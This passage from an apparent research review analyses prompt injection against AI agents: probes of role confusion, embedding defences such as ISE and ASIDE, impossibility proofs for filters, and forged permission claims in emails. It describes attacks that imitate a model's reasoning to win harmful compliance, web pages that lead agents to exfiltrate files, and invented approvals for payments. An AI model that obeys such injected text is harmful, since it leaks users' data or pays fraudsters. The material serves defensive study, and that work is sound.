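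Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the hidden states), which goes further than their measurements. Their probe reads one set of directions in the hidden states, and these directions respond to both tags and style. The model may still hold information about the tag elsewhere. *ASIDE* reports that in ordinary models, a trained probe can reliably separate instructions from data after several layers, even when the data contains an instruction. Position may have helped that probe, because the data came after the instruction. A safer conclusion is that style strongly affects the internal signal that tags also affect. A model could contain enough information to identify the source of a message and still fail to use it.

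### Does role confusion cause attacks to succeed?

To test whether confusion matters, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that adds text to a user message or a tool result. The text imitates the model's own reasoning and includes a justification for complying. Because a model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning, text that it mistakes for its own reasoning should have unusual influence. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded on about 60% of a benchmark's harmful requests, compared with 0 to 4% for the requests alone. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers hid the imitation in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the agent tried to send out a private file in 56 to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

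They then reworded each imitation so that the argument stayed the same but no longer sounded like the model's reasoning. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. This is good evidence that style causes the attack to succeed, although rewording can also change how persuasive a text is in other ways.

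In the best-known result, Ye and colleagues used a probe to measure the reasoning score of the injected text in 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half with the original imitation and half with the reworded one. When they grouped the attempts by score, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest-scoring group. These scores could be used to predict an attack's success before the model began its response.

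Part of that rise comes from the rewording itself. Rewording lowered the average reasoning score from 79% to 29% and also made the attacks fail, so the groups at the two ends probably differ largely in how many reworded attempts they contain. These attempts were also jailbreaks, not indirect injections.

A second experiment is closer to the email assistant's situation. The researchers placed the same harmful command in web pages inside 212 different frames, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. A claim of authorship could have helped the attack without affecting the internal role, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for the role each frame claimed. The user score still predicted success. They estimated that an increase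 of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

Even this link between the internal state and the outcome is a correlation. Both interventions changed the text, which could have affected the hidden states and the model's obedience separately. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, change only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, and see whether the agent still obeyed. Ye and colleagues did not report such a test.

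They infer that current models resist injections mainly by memorising known attacks, and that this approach has a drawback, because a model trained to distrust text that sounds like reasoning would also have to distrust its own reasoning. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quoted their warning that without "genuine role perception" defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game". The warning is consistent with the success of adaptive attackers against published defences, but the probe evidence covers four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Running such probes on the most resistant commercial models would require access to their hidden states.

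### A score for separating instructions from data

Before anyone measured internal roles, Zverev and colleagues had proposed a definition of separation that depends only on behaviour. They treat a language model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let $s$ be a task, $d$ some data and $x$ an extra instruction. The separation score compares what the model produces when $x$ is in the data with what it produces when $x$ is among the instructions:

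$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\, D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and the average is over examples drawn from a distribution $p$. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero, because the extra instruction has the same effect in either place.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues built a test from 9,160 examples. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a statement about a product launch, and an extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. A model that answers the question will almost certainly write "murder", and a model that only judges the sentiment almost certainly won't. Among the cases where the model writes the telltale word when the question is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it doesn't write the word when the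 question is in the data.

Without a special prompt, the models of 2024 did badly. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, and larger models in a family tended to score lower than smaller ones. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then carried out only 50.0% of the extra instructions they should have followed, down from 67.8%. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3% without this loss. However, GPT-4 had helped to write the test, and it still followed hundreds of instructions in the data.

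These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had no separate input for data, so the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, even though developers train models to answer users. The score also has limited use for judging later designs, because a model can score perfectly by ignoring everything in the data that looks like an instruction, including text it needed to translate or summarise.

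### Putting the role into the embeddings

An ordinary role tag marks the edges of a message. In a long document, most tokens are far from any marker, and an attacker may imitate the markers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed giving every token its own mark. Their method, ISE, learns one vector for each of four roles (system, user, data and output) and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role:

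$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

The first term depends on the token $x_m$, as in any language model, and the second depends on the token's role $h_m$. The word "forward" therefore has one input vector when the user types it and a different one when it arrives in an email. A later design, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), adds a second learned vector for each role.

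Wu and colleagues tested ISE on a fixed set of injections. A model trained on ordinary examples resisted 66% of attacks with ISE and 51% with delimiters alone. When the training data also included injections, both versions resisted over 99% of familiar attacks, and ISE helped mainly when the injected text appeared in a new position, where it raised resistance from 83% to 90%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

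ASIDE uses a fixed rotation of 90 degrees instead of a learned vector. It groups the numbers in a data token's embedding into pairs and turns each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$. The model only has to learn how to use the difference. The developer's software selects which tokens to rotate. An email client, for example, can label all incoming mail as data, and nothing a stranger writes in a message, including a forged marker, can change that label.

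ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with identically trained models that used delimiters. The average success rate of fixed injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Some attacks still worked even though the role was available inside the network, where a probe could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layer onward.

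The ASIDE paper also reports a kind of test missing from the work on role confusion. The test kept the wording of an injected instruction but gave its tokens instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings. The model then followed the instruction nearly twice as often. Since only the embeddings changed, marking text as data causes some of the resistance to injection, at least in a model trained to use the mark.

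Later tests partly support both designs. ISE had shown almost no benefit in the ASIDE paper's experiments, but *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B followed 49.1% of injected instructions without a defence, 14.0% with ISE and 5.7% with ASIDE. Both designs also made the model ignore more of the text it was supposed to process. The attacks were fixed, and differences in training may account for some of the improvement. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to models that reason before answering and found that it made them worse at calling tools, a serious drawback for an agent. The paper proposes a different design, in which learned gates in the attention layers use separate channels for trusted, untrusted and template tokens.

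Developers must also choose how to mark an agent's own output, a choice they can avoid in a single exchange. The original ASIDE treated responses as data, whereas *Heads of Security* treats everything the model generates as trusted. With the second approach, if the email assistant copies a stranger's request into its reasoning, the copy is marked as trusted even though the email was not. If output counts as data, the agent's own plan has the same status as the email.

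### What an unforgeable tag cannot do

Suppose that a tag is impossible to forge and that the model always represents it correctly. The marked text still affects the output, because of how attention works. At each layer, the model updates a token by taking a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} > 0$$

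Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $\alpha_{tj}$ is its weight. Marking a token as data changes both, but in the standard design no weight is exactly zero. Developers could block the data by forcing its weights to zero, but then the assistant couldn't read the flight number in the airline's email. The assistant has to let the email determine which number it sends, but not where it sends it. The tag makes that distinction easier to learn, but no part of the network enforces it.

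This limit is separate from the one in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a theoretical paper about models that embed trusted and untrusted tokens identically. ISE and ASIDE embed them differently, so the paper's assumption doesn't hold for them, but they still rely on training to determine how the model responds to the mark. Even a correct mark doesn't help against the forged airline email, because the false flight number really is data.

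## Two proofs that defences must leave gaps, and what they show

Delimiters, safety training and rotated embeddings all leave the final decision to what the model has learned, so none of them guarantees protection. In 2026 two groups of researchers published proofs that large classes of defence can't guarantee it. If the proofs are sound and describe real agents, they provide the support that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre lacked for its stronger claim that nobody can fully mitigate prompt injection.

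### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar put forward an impossibility theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider a model that reads trusted text $s$ from the developer, followed by untrusted text $u$. The outputs that matter are its control decisions: whether to refuse, call a tool, route a request elsewhere or write to memory. These decisions should depend on what the untrusted text means, and not on how somebody worded or encoded it. If $u$ and $u'$ have the same meaning, then

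$$C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

where $C$ stands for the probabilities of the model's control decisions. Pant and colleagues call this property Semantic-Faithful Control. A model that has it may refuse a harmful request, but it must refuse just as often when the same request arrives in translation or with meaningless characters added.

Pant and colleagues start from the fact that an ordinary model embeds a token the same way regardless of who wrote it. They compared system prompts from four public collections with 50,000 user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

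Shared embeddings limit how well anyone can guess where a piece of text came from. Suppose a guesser sees one internal representation $z$. Trusted text produces it with probability $P(z)$ and untrusted text with probability $Q(z)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. The best strategy is to name whichever source produces $z$ more often, and the guesser is then wrong whenever the rarer source produced it. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

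$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$$

At a distance of 0, this gives an error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. At 0.9 the rate is 5%, and it reaches zero only at 1. In the vocabulary data from Pant and colleagues, the distance for single tokens is between 0.45 and 0.48. Someone who saw only one token would therefore name the wrong source about 26% of the time.

The next premise is that untrusted text reaches the model's control decisions through attention. The last premise is that people can reword, translate or re-encode a command in endless ways, while training covers a finite number of these versions. Correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on the rest.

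Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and therefore that none can prevent every prompt injection. Their conclusion does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention is built so that untrusted text cannot affect control decisions, or systems where software outside the model authorises each action.

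### Where the argument falls short

The premises support the claim about guarantees, but not the last step of the proof. There, Pant and colleagues take a rewording that training didn't cover, observe that nothing guarantees the right decision on it, and infer that the property "fails" there. But a decision can be right without being guaranteed. A network that learns from a thousand examples to recognise even numbers may have learned to check only the last digit, in which case it is right about every number, even though the examples don't prove it.

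A model that refuses every request is a counterexample to the stronger reading. It can share embeddings, attend to untrusted text and come out of finite training, yet it makes the same decision for every wording. Nobody would want such a model, but it satisfies the premises and has the property, so the premises can't imply that the property fails. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues make the weaker claim that learned defences cannot "guarantee" faithful control. Their corollary that perfect prevention is impossible goes further than the proof.

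Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to injection. An email assistant that obeys every command in every email, however the sender phrases it, has the property perfectly. An assistant could also reject every injection and still lack the property, for example by asking for confirmation slightly more often when a harmless request is in French. So even a valid proof that models lack the property would not show, without a further argument, that they are vulnerable to injection.

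The premise about guessing the source also has a weak point. The two distributions certainly overlap for single tokens, but after a few layers a token's hidden state also reflects its position, the role markers and the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues only assume that the distributions still overlap at that depth. They argue that a model with complete separation couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. The probe results in *ASIDE* suggest otherwise, since the two kinds of token were perfectly separable in its modified models, which still did their tasks. Probes were also reliable in the deeper layers of ordinary models. This matters for the formula because any classifier that is right with probability $a$ on equal numbers of both kinds shows that the distance is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 99% would mean a distance of at least 0.98.

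Such probes use ordinary text, very unlike the text an attacker chooses. The evidence of role confusion makes some overlap plausible, but it is still an assumption, and Pant and colleagues support it with measurements of something else.

They took 300 texts of each kind, averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over each text, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups. It was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer they measured. They interpreted these figures as showing substantial overlap throughout. But *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) defines MMD and total variation as members of one family of distances, each measuring how far apart the averages of a function can be under two distributions. Total variation allows any bounded function, whereas MMD allows only a restricted class, in this case smooth functions. If every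 trusted text produced a number whose third and last decimal digit was even, and every untrusted text one whose last digit was odd, that digit would identify the source without error, so the total variation distance would be 1. The MMD could still be close to 0, because a smooth function hardly changes between neighbouring numbers.

An MMD value therefore gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance. An inequality in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) implies that the MMD Pant and colleagues used is at most twice that distance. Their value of 0.91 means the distance is at least 0.45, but it could be as high as 1, which would mean the distributions don't overlap. A larger sample wouldn't have solved the problem. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains that no estimator converges on the total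 variation distance for every pair of distributions, and offers MMD as a lower bound.

Pant and colleagues also tried five known kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they had set up as financial assistants with strict rules. Both models refused all five. The injected text changed the length and tone of the answers, which shows that it reached the models' computation, but Pant and colleagues accept that it changed no control decision. They say the two models have identical internal geometry and attribute Llama's resistance to training added on top of it. But they report layer measurements only for Llama, and the vocabulary figures for the two models differ (66% and 82%).

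They have better evidence in a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, who found meaningless strings that, when added to a request, made models comply where they had refused. Those particular models did violate the property, but it took an experiment to show this.

### The comparison with buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an old flaw in ordinary software. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. If a program copies more data into memory than it reserved space for, the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can get the processor to run it as code.

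Engineers took about three decades to contain the problem. From 1998, compilers could place a known value, called a canary, beside the vulnerable space so that a program could detect overwriting. Operating systems began loading programs at unpredictable addresses. In 2003 the chipmaker AMD introduced a hardware mark that stops the processor from executing data. Programmers also moved to languages such as Rust and Java, which rule out most of these errors. In the comparison, an injection classifier is like a canary because both make attacks harder without removing the cause. The hardware mark corresponds to a model that separates instructions from data by design.

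The history fits the earlier evidence that in-model defences make attacks harder. It also shows that attackers can get around separation. When processors stopped executing data, attackers began chaining together pieces of code already in the program instead of supplying their own. The forged airline email similarly gets the assistant to do the damage with its own tools while following its user's legitimate request.

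The analogy is weakest at the hardware mark. In a processor, executing an instruction is an exact operation that a circuit can forbid for a region of memory. No single operation in a language model corresponds to following an instruction, so designers have nothing equally definite to forbid. Pant and colleagues say that the analogy is explanatory and plays no part in the proof. They treat ASIDE as an early form of the separation they call for, but some fixed injections still worked against it, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be insecure.

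### The defence trilemma

Many developers leave the model alone and put a filter in front of it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, treat such a filter as a function $D$ that takes a prompt and passes a prompt on to the model, perhaps after rewriting it. A second function $f$ gives the risk of each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its risk is below a threshold $\tau$. A developer might want three things from the filter:

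- it is continuous, so that very similar prompts lead to very similar rewrites
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged
- it is complete, so that every prompt it passes on is safe

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no filter can have all three if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), risk varies continuously across it, and it contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

The proof is easiest to follow on a line. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let the risk of each prompt be the number itself, so $f(x)=x$, and set the threshold at 0.5. The filter must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. As these prompts approach 0.5, so do the filter's outputs, and because the filter is continuous, $D(0.5)=0.5$. That output is not below the threshold, so the filter is incomplete.

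In this example, a continuous filter needn't fail anywhere else. It could leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and turn any riskier prompt $x$ into $1-x$. The table compares this "folding" filter with one that refuses every prompt from 0.5 upwards by replacing it with the harmless prompt 0.

| Risk of the prompt | Risk after the folding filter | Risk after the refusing filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
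| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The folding filter fails on only one prompt, and just barely. A developer could prevent this failure by sacrificing a little usefulness, using a continuous filter that turns every prompt riskier than 0.49 into one of risk 0.49. The only safe prompts it would alter are those with risks between 0.49 and 0.5.

The refusing filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and is complete, but the theorem doesn't rule it out because the filter isn't continuous. Its output drops from almost 0.5 to 0 between one prompt and the next. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample in an appendix, and they exclude blocklists and discrete classifiers from their result. In their introduction, however, they list classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they rule out. Injection classifiers such as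 PromptGuard and PIGuard normally either flag a text or let it through, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Those classifiers fail against adaptive attackers because they only estimate the risk $f$, a problem the trilemma leaves out. The refusing filter works on the line because it uses the exact risk of every prompt, which nobody can calculate for real text. An attacker looks for a dangerous prompt that the classifier scores as harmless, and can find one whether or not the filter is continuous. For an agent, the risk also depends on who wrote the text.

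### When a whole region stays unsafe

A single borderline prompt would hardly trouble anyone, and Bhatt and colleagues go on to prove stronger results under stronger assumptions. If neither the risk nor the filter's output can change faster than some fixed rate, prompts close to the fixed boundary prompt must also come out close to the threshold. A whole region stays above the threshold if

$$G > \ell\,(K+1)$$

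and the filter moves prompts in unhelpful directions. Here $G$ is how steeply risk rises at the boundary, $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the filter's own changes alter the risk, and $K$ limits how far apart the filter can push two neighbouring prompts. On the line, risk changes at rate 1 in both directions, so for any filter that moves prompts at all the condition reads $1 > K+1$, which is never true. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the same holds wherever $\ell$ is as large as the steepest slope of the risk. The unsafe region needs a defence that mostly shifts prompts sideways, along directions in which their risk hardly changes.

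Their trial illustrates this. They scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid that recorded how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They first checked the theorem with a "defence" that changed nothing, so its correct prediction that all 66 would stay unsafe was trivial. Next they built a smooth defence that moved every point at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which risk falls fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, but 65 others were also unsafe under this defence.

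They also tested discontinuous defences, which moved points towards safe cells. When the defence could move points only one grid step, 55 cells remained unsafe. When it could move them up to eight steps, none did. We can infer little about practical filters from this, because moving a point on a chart of scores is much easier than rewriting a dangerous prompt into a useful safe one. But the experiment provides no evidence that filters in general must leave gaps.

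### What the computer check covers, and whether text is continuous

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The files contain about 360 theorems, with no steps left unproved. This check shows that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions, but it can't show whether real prompts form a connected space, whether a model's risk varies continuously, or whether developers build continuous filters. Lean also verified that the persistent unsafe region is empty when $\ell$ equals the steepest slope, which limits the theory's reach.

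Text doesn't fit those assumptions well. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, so there is no prompt halfway between "send" and "sent". If prompts are isolated points, the space isn't connected, and the boundary the proof depends on disappears. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A filter that turns the unsafe prompt into the safe one is continuous in the mathematical sense, leaves the safe prompt unchanged and is complete.

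One of their replies is that any finite set of measured prompts can be placed in a larger, connected space, with a continuous risk function that agrees with all the measurements. The theorem then holds in the larger space, but the boundary point may not correspond to any text a person could send. A neural network calculates with continuous quantities internally, but a tiny change can still flip the result when it chooses a token or when a classifier compares its score with a cut-off.

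They also prove a version for finite sets that doesn't require continuity. Suppose the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two different prompts the same output. If it turned an unsafe prompt $u$ into a safe prompt $v$, then $u$ and $v$ would both come out as $v$, which contradicts the assumption. So every unsafe prompt stays unsafe. A complete filter must therefore give some different prompts the same output, as a refusal does. The filtered prompt then no longer identifies the original, so a developer who wants to investigate attacks has to record the original before filtering it.

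Bhatt and colleagues sensibly conclude that the threshold should be low enough that borderline behaviour is harmless. In their data, the trilemma doesn't apply to GPT-5 Mini at a threshold of 0.5, because none of the prompts they tried pushed its risk score above that value.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A third result rests on cryptography and applies to filters that simply refuse. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues including the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, starts from the fact that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. A filter has to read every message, so a large one would add delay and expense. If it were as capable as the model, its owner would also have to work out how to make the filter itself trustworthy.

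Ball and colleagues' proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The puzzles are quick to create, but nobody can solve them much faster than intended. Ball and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The model has time to solve the puzzle and uncover the hidden request, which the filter can't detect.

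The theorem establishes that such a model exists. In the first version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues allowed that the model in the proof may behave in a "contrived" way, since they designed it to uncover and carry out hidden requests. The later version argues that real models sometimes behave in comparably strange ways. Ball and colleagues also have a stronger reply. Someone who imposes a filter from outside, without access to a model's weights, needs it to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That rules out a universal guarantee from external filters that use little compute, but it doesn't show that a developer's filter must fail for the particular model it protects. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as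 true of every filter-based system.

A companion theorem concerns filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. However, it deals with answers whose harm is very hard to calculate, such as a complicated business plan with damaging consequences years later. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as it is in many dangerous actions by agents. For example, when the email assistant is about to send sales figures to an unknown address, a filter can check the address.

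Recent work has tested the cryptographic assumption. Anyone who could factor certain large numbers could easily open the best-known time-lock puzzle. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't identify the affected systems, so the consequences for this puzzle are unclear. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which needs far too much computation to run at present. It also describes stronger evidence for the security of lattices without that structure. If every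 known puzzle were broken, the proof would lose its support, but filters that use little computation would be no better at recognising attacks.

### The scope of each result

| Result | Main assumptions | Defences covered | Defences left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparability theorem, Pant and colleagues | Trusted and untrusted text share embeddings and attention; their hidden states overlap; training is finite | Delimiters, safety training and other learned defences inside the model, which lack a guarantee but need not fail | Separate encoders; attention that blocks untrusted text by design; software outside the model that authorises actions |
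| Defence trilemma, Bhatt and colleagues | Prompts form a connected space; risk is continuous; some prompts are safe and some unsafe | A continuous filter that rewrites prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged | Filters that refuse outright; safety training; changes to the model's design; output filters; combined defences; human review |
| Limit on input filters, Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model; innocent prompts are varied | Cheap filters that must work for every model without access to its internals | Filters with as much computing power as the model; defences that use the model's internals |
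| Limit on output filters, Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist; harm is very hard to calculate | Efficient filters on answers, including ones slower than the model | Checks for harm that is easy to recognise |

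## True and false claims the agent cannot tell apart

A filter can stop the email assistant from sending sales figures to an unknown address because the address is a warning sign. Other attacks have no such sign. Suppose a company's finance assistant reads an email from an employee asking for a travel refund and saying that the department head has approved it. The company wants the assistant to pay if the head did approve it, but the payment is fraud if the sender invented the approval. The email may be identical word for word in both cases.

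Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use an email like this to argue that an injection is often a false claim about the situation, and that looking for stray commands in the data misses the problem. The employee is allowed to ask for a refund and the assistant should act on such requests, so the right response depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that prevents retrieved content from influencing any action would block the fraud, but also every genuine refund.

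*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examines 41 defences and finds that 34 can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent reads along the way, such as a configuration file that the user told it to follow. These defences treat only the user's own prompt as authoritative.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to describe what such an email can falsify. Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, where they aren't hiding anything. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting, however much of it moves. People don't lose privacy when they report their earnings to the tax authorities, but a friend who passes on details of someone's troubled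 marriage breaks a norm.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters for a norm of this kind: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may move. For example, people in the street can normally see who is looking at them. A street camera removes that condition, even if, as its defenders say, any passer-by could see the same things.

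Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the five parameters from sharing information to taking actions. The refund email can be broken down like this:

| Parameter | Question about an action | Refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The employee, or someone using the employee's name |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employee and the company |
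| Information type | What kind of action or data is it? | A payment for travel |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The department head's approval |

An attacker can give any of these parameters a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. For instance, text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. The attacker can also leave the parameters alone and argue that the action would serve the user, perhaps because an important client has been waiting for days and may go elsewhere. A quick reply does help the user if that client exists.

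This account fits the refund email better than it fits crude injections. An agent can reject a command to disregard the user without checking any facts, because such a command would be wrong in almost any setting. Other researchers have also moved away from judging text or actions in isolation. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who ordered it and what task it serves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes injection as a way around authorisation and warns that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

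### Why identical evidence forces an error

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit on what any agent can achieve, and the proof doesn't depend on the theory of privacy. Let $w^+$ be the situation in which the department head approved the refund, and $w^-$ the one in which an attacker invented the approval. Let $O(w)$ be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its history, its memory, the results of its tools and the outcome of any checks. Suppose the two situations look the same:

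$$O(w^+) = O(w^-)$$

The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, which is the same in both situations, so it pays with the same probability $q$ in each. The probability that it complies with the attack is $q$, and the probability that it wrongly refuses the genuine request is $1-q$. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If the agent follows a fixed rule, $q$ is either 0 or 1, and the agent is always wrong in one of the situations.

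An agent that cannot tell true claims from false ones can still be right most of the time if attacks are rare. If one payment request in a hundred is an attack, an agent that always pays is right 99% of the time.

The proof would apply equally to a human clerk with the same evidence. It makes no assumptions about embeddings or continuous filters, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the inseparability theorem and the defence trilemma. But it assumes that two indistinguishable situations exist, which is the hard part to establish. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They say errors will persist if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, but they don't prove that any real deployment meets this condition.

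The company in the example could record approvals in a system that only department heads can write to. The assistant could then look up the refund and tell a genuine approval from an invented one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless new contexts, and each check covers only some of them. That is true, but a company can let the assistant act only on claims it can check. The assistant will then refuse to act on some true claims.

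The check must also rely on something the attacker can't write. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) studied ordinary-language labels that identify a message's source to a model. Even with a strong label, a Claude model failed to refuse in 52% of cases when the attacker forged the source, up from 13%. Preventing this requires authentication outside the text, such as a cryptographic signature or a channel that identifies the sender.

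Authentication proves who made a claim, which is enough to establish some claims but not others. A signed message from a department head shows that a refund is approved, because the head approves it by saying so. A signed email from an airline proves who supplied the flight number, but the number may still be wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes the same distinction for agent memory, where a trust label records the channel through which an item arrived, not whether the item is true.

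*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that sets each item's authority according to the channel it came through. Outside content gets the lowest level, however often an attacker repeats it, and only the people the agent works for can raise that level, by endorsing the item. This prevents outside content from authorising an action, but a genuine approval in an outside email has no more authority than a forged one until they endorse it.

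The detector in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) misses some attacks, as the proof predicts. It checks which tools an agent uses, what kinds of source its inputs come from, and whether the user authorised the operation. If the user tells the agent to act on a document and an attacker changes a value in it, the detector cannot distinguish the attacked run from a legitimate one. The paper excludes these cases from its tests on the grounds that the agent did only what the user authorised. This is a defensible definition of a violation, but the user can still lose money by paying the wrong amount.

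### Choosing between the two errors

When no check is available, the better choice depends on how common attacks are and what each error costs. Suppose 1% of the refund requests are attacks, a successful attack costs the company $10,000, and a wrongful refusal costs $50. Approving every request costs an average of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 per request, while refusing every request costs 0.99 × $50 = $49.50. Refusing every request is therefore cheaper, even though 99% of the refusals are wrong.

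If the company caps the loss from an attack at $1,000, paying every request costs $10 on average, while refusing still costs $49.50. Paying is now the better choice, although the assistant has not improved at recognising attacks. OpenAI recommends this kind of limit for customer service agents, with ordinary software restricting how much any one customer can receive in refunds. A limit on each payment would be weaker, because an attacker could ask several times.

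Hermon and colleagues give a general rule for choosing between keeping and dropping suspicious text, and it applies here too. If $\alpha$ is the probability of an attack, $C_a$ the cost of complying with one and $C_r$ the cost of a wrongful refusal, refusing is better when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_a}$$

Without the cap, the threshold is about 0.5%, so refusing is better when 1% of requests are attacks. The cap raises the threshold to about 4.8%. That leaves some safety margin above 1%, which the company may need because an assistant that pays everyone is likely to attract more attackers.

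Deciding at random doesn't help. Without the cap, an assistant that pays with probability $q$ costs an average of $100q + 49.5(1-q)$ dollars per request, which is lowest when $q$ is 0. A reliable check would be worth up to \$49.50 per request without the cap, but only up to \$10 with it. A check such as asking the user is worthwhile only if the user's time costs less than the check is worth.

### How agents respond to claims of permission

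Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test how well current defences and models handle claims of permission. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which either said that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act or was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the stock phrases of older injections.

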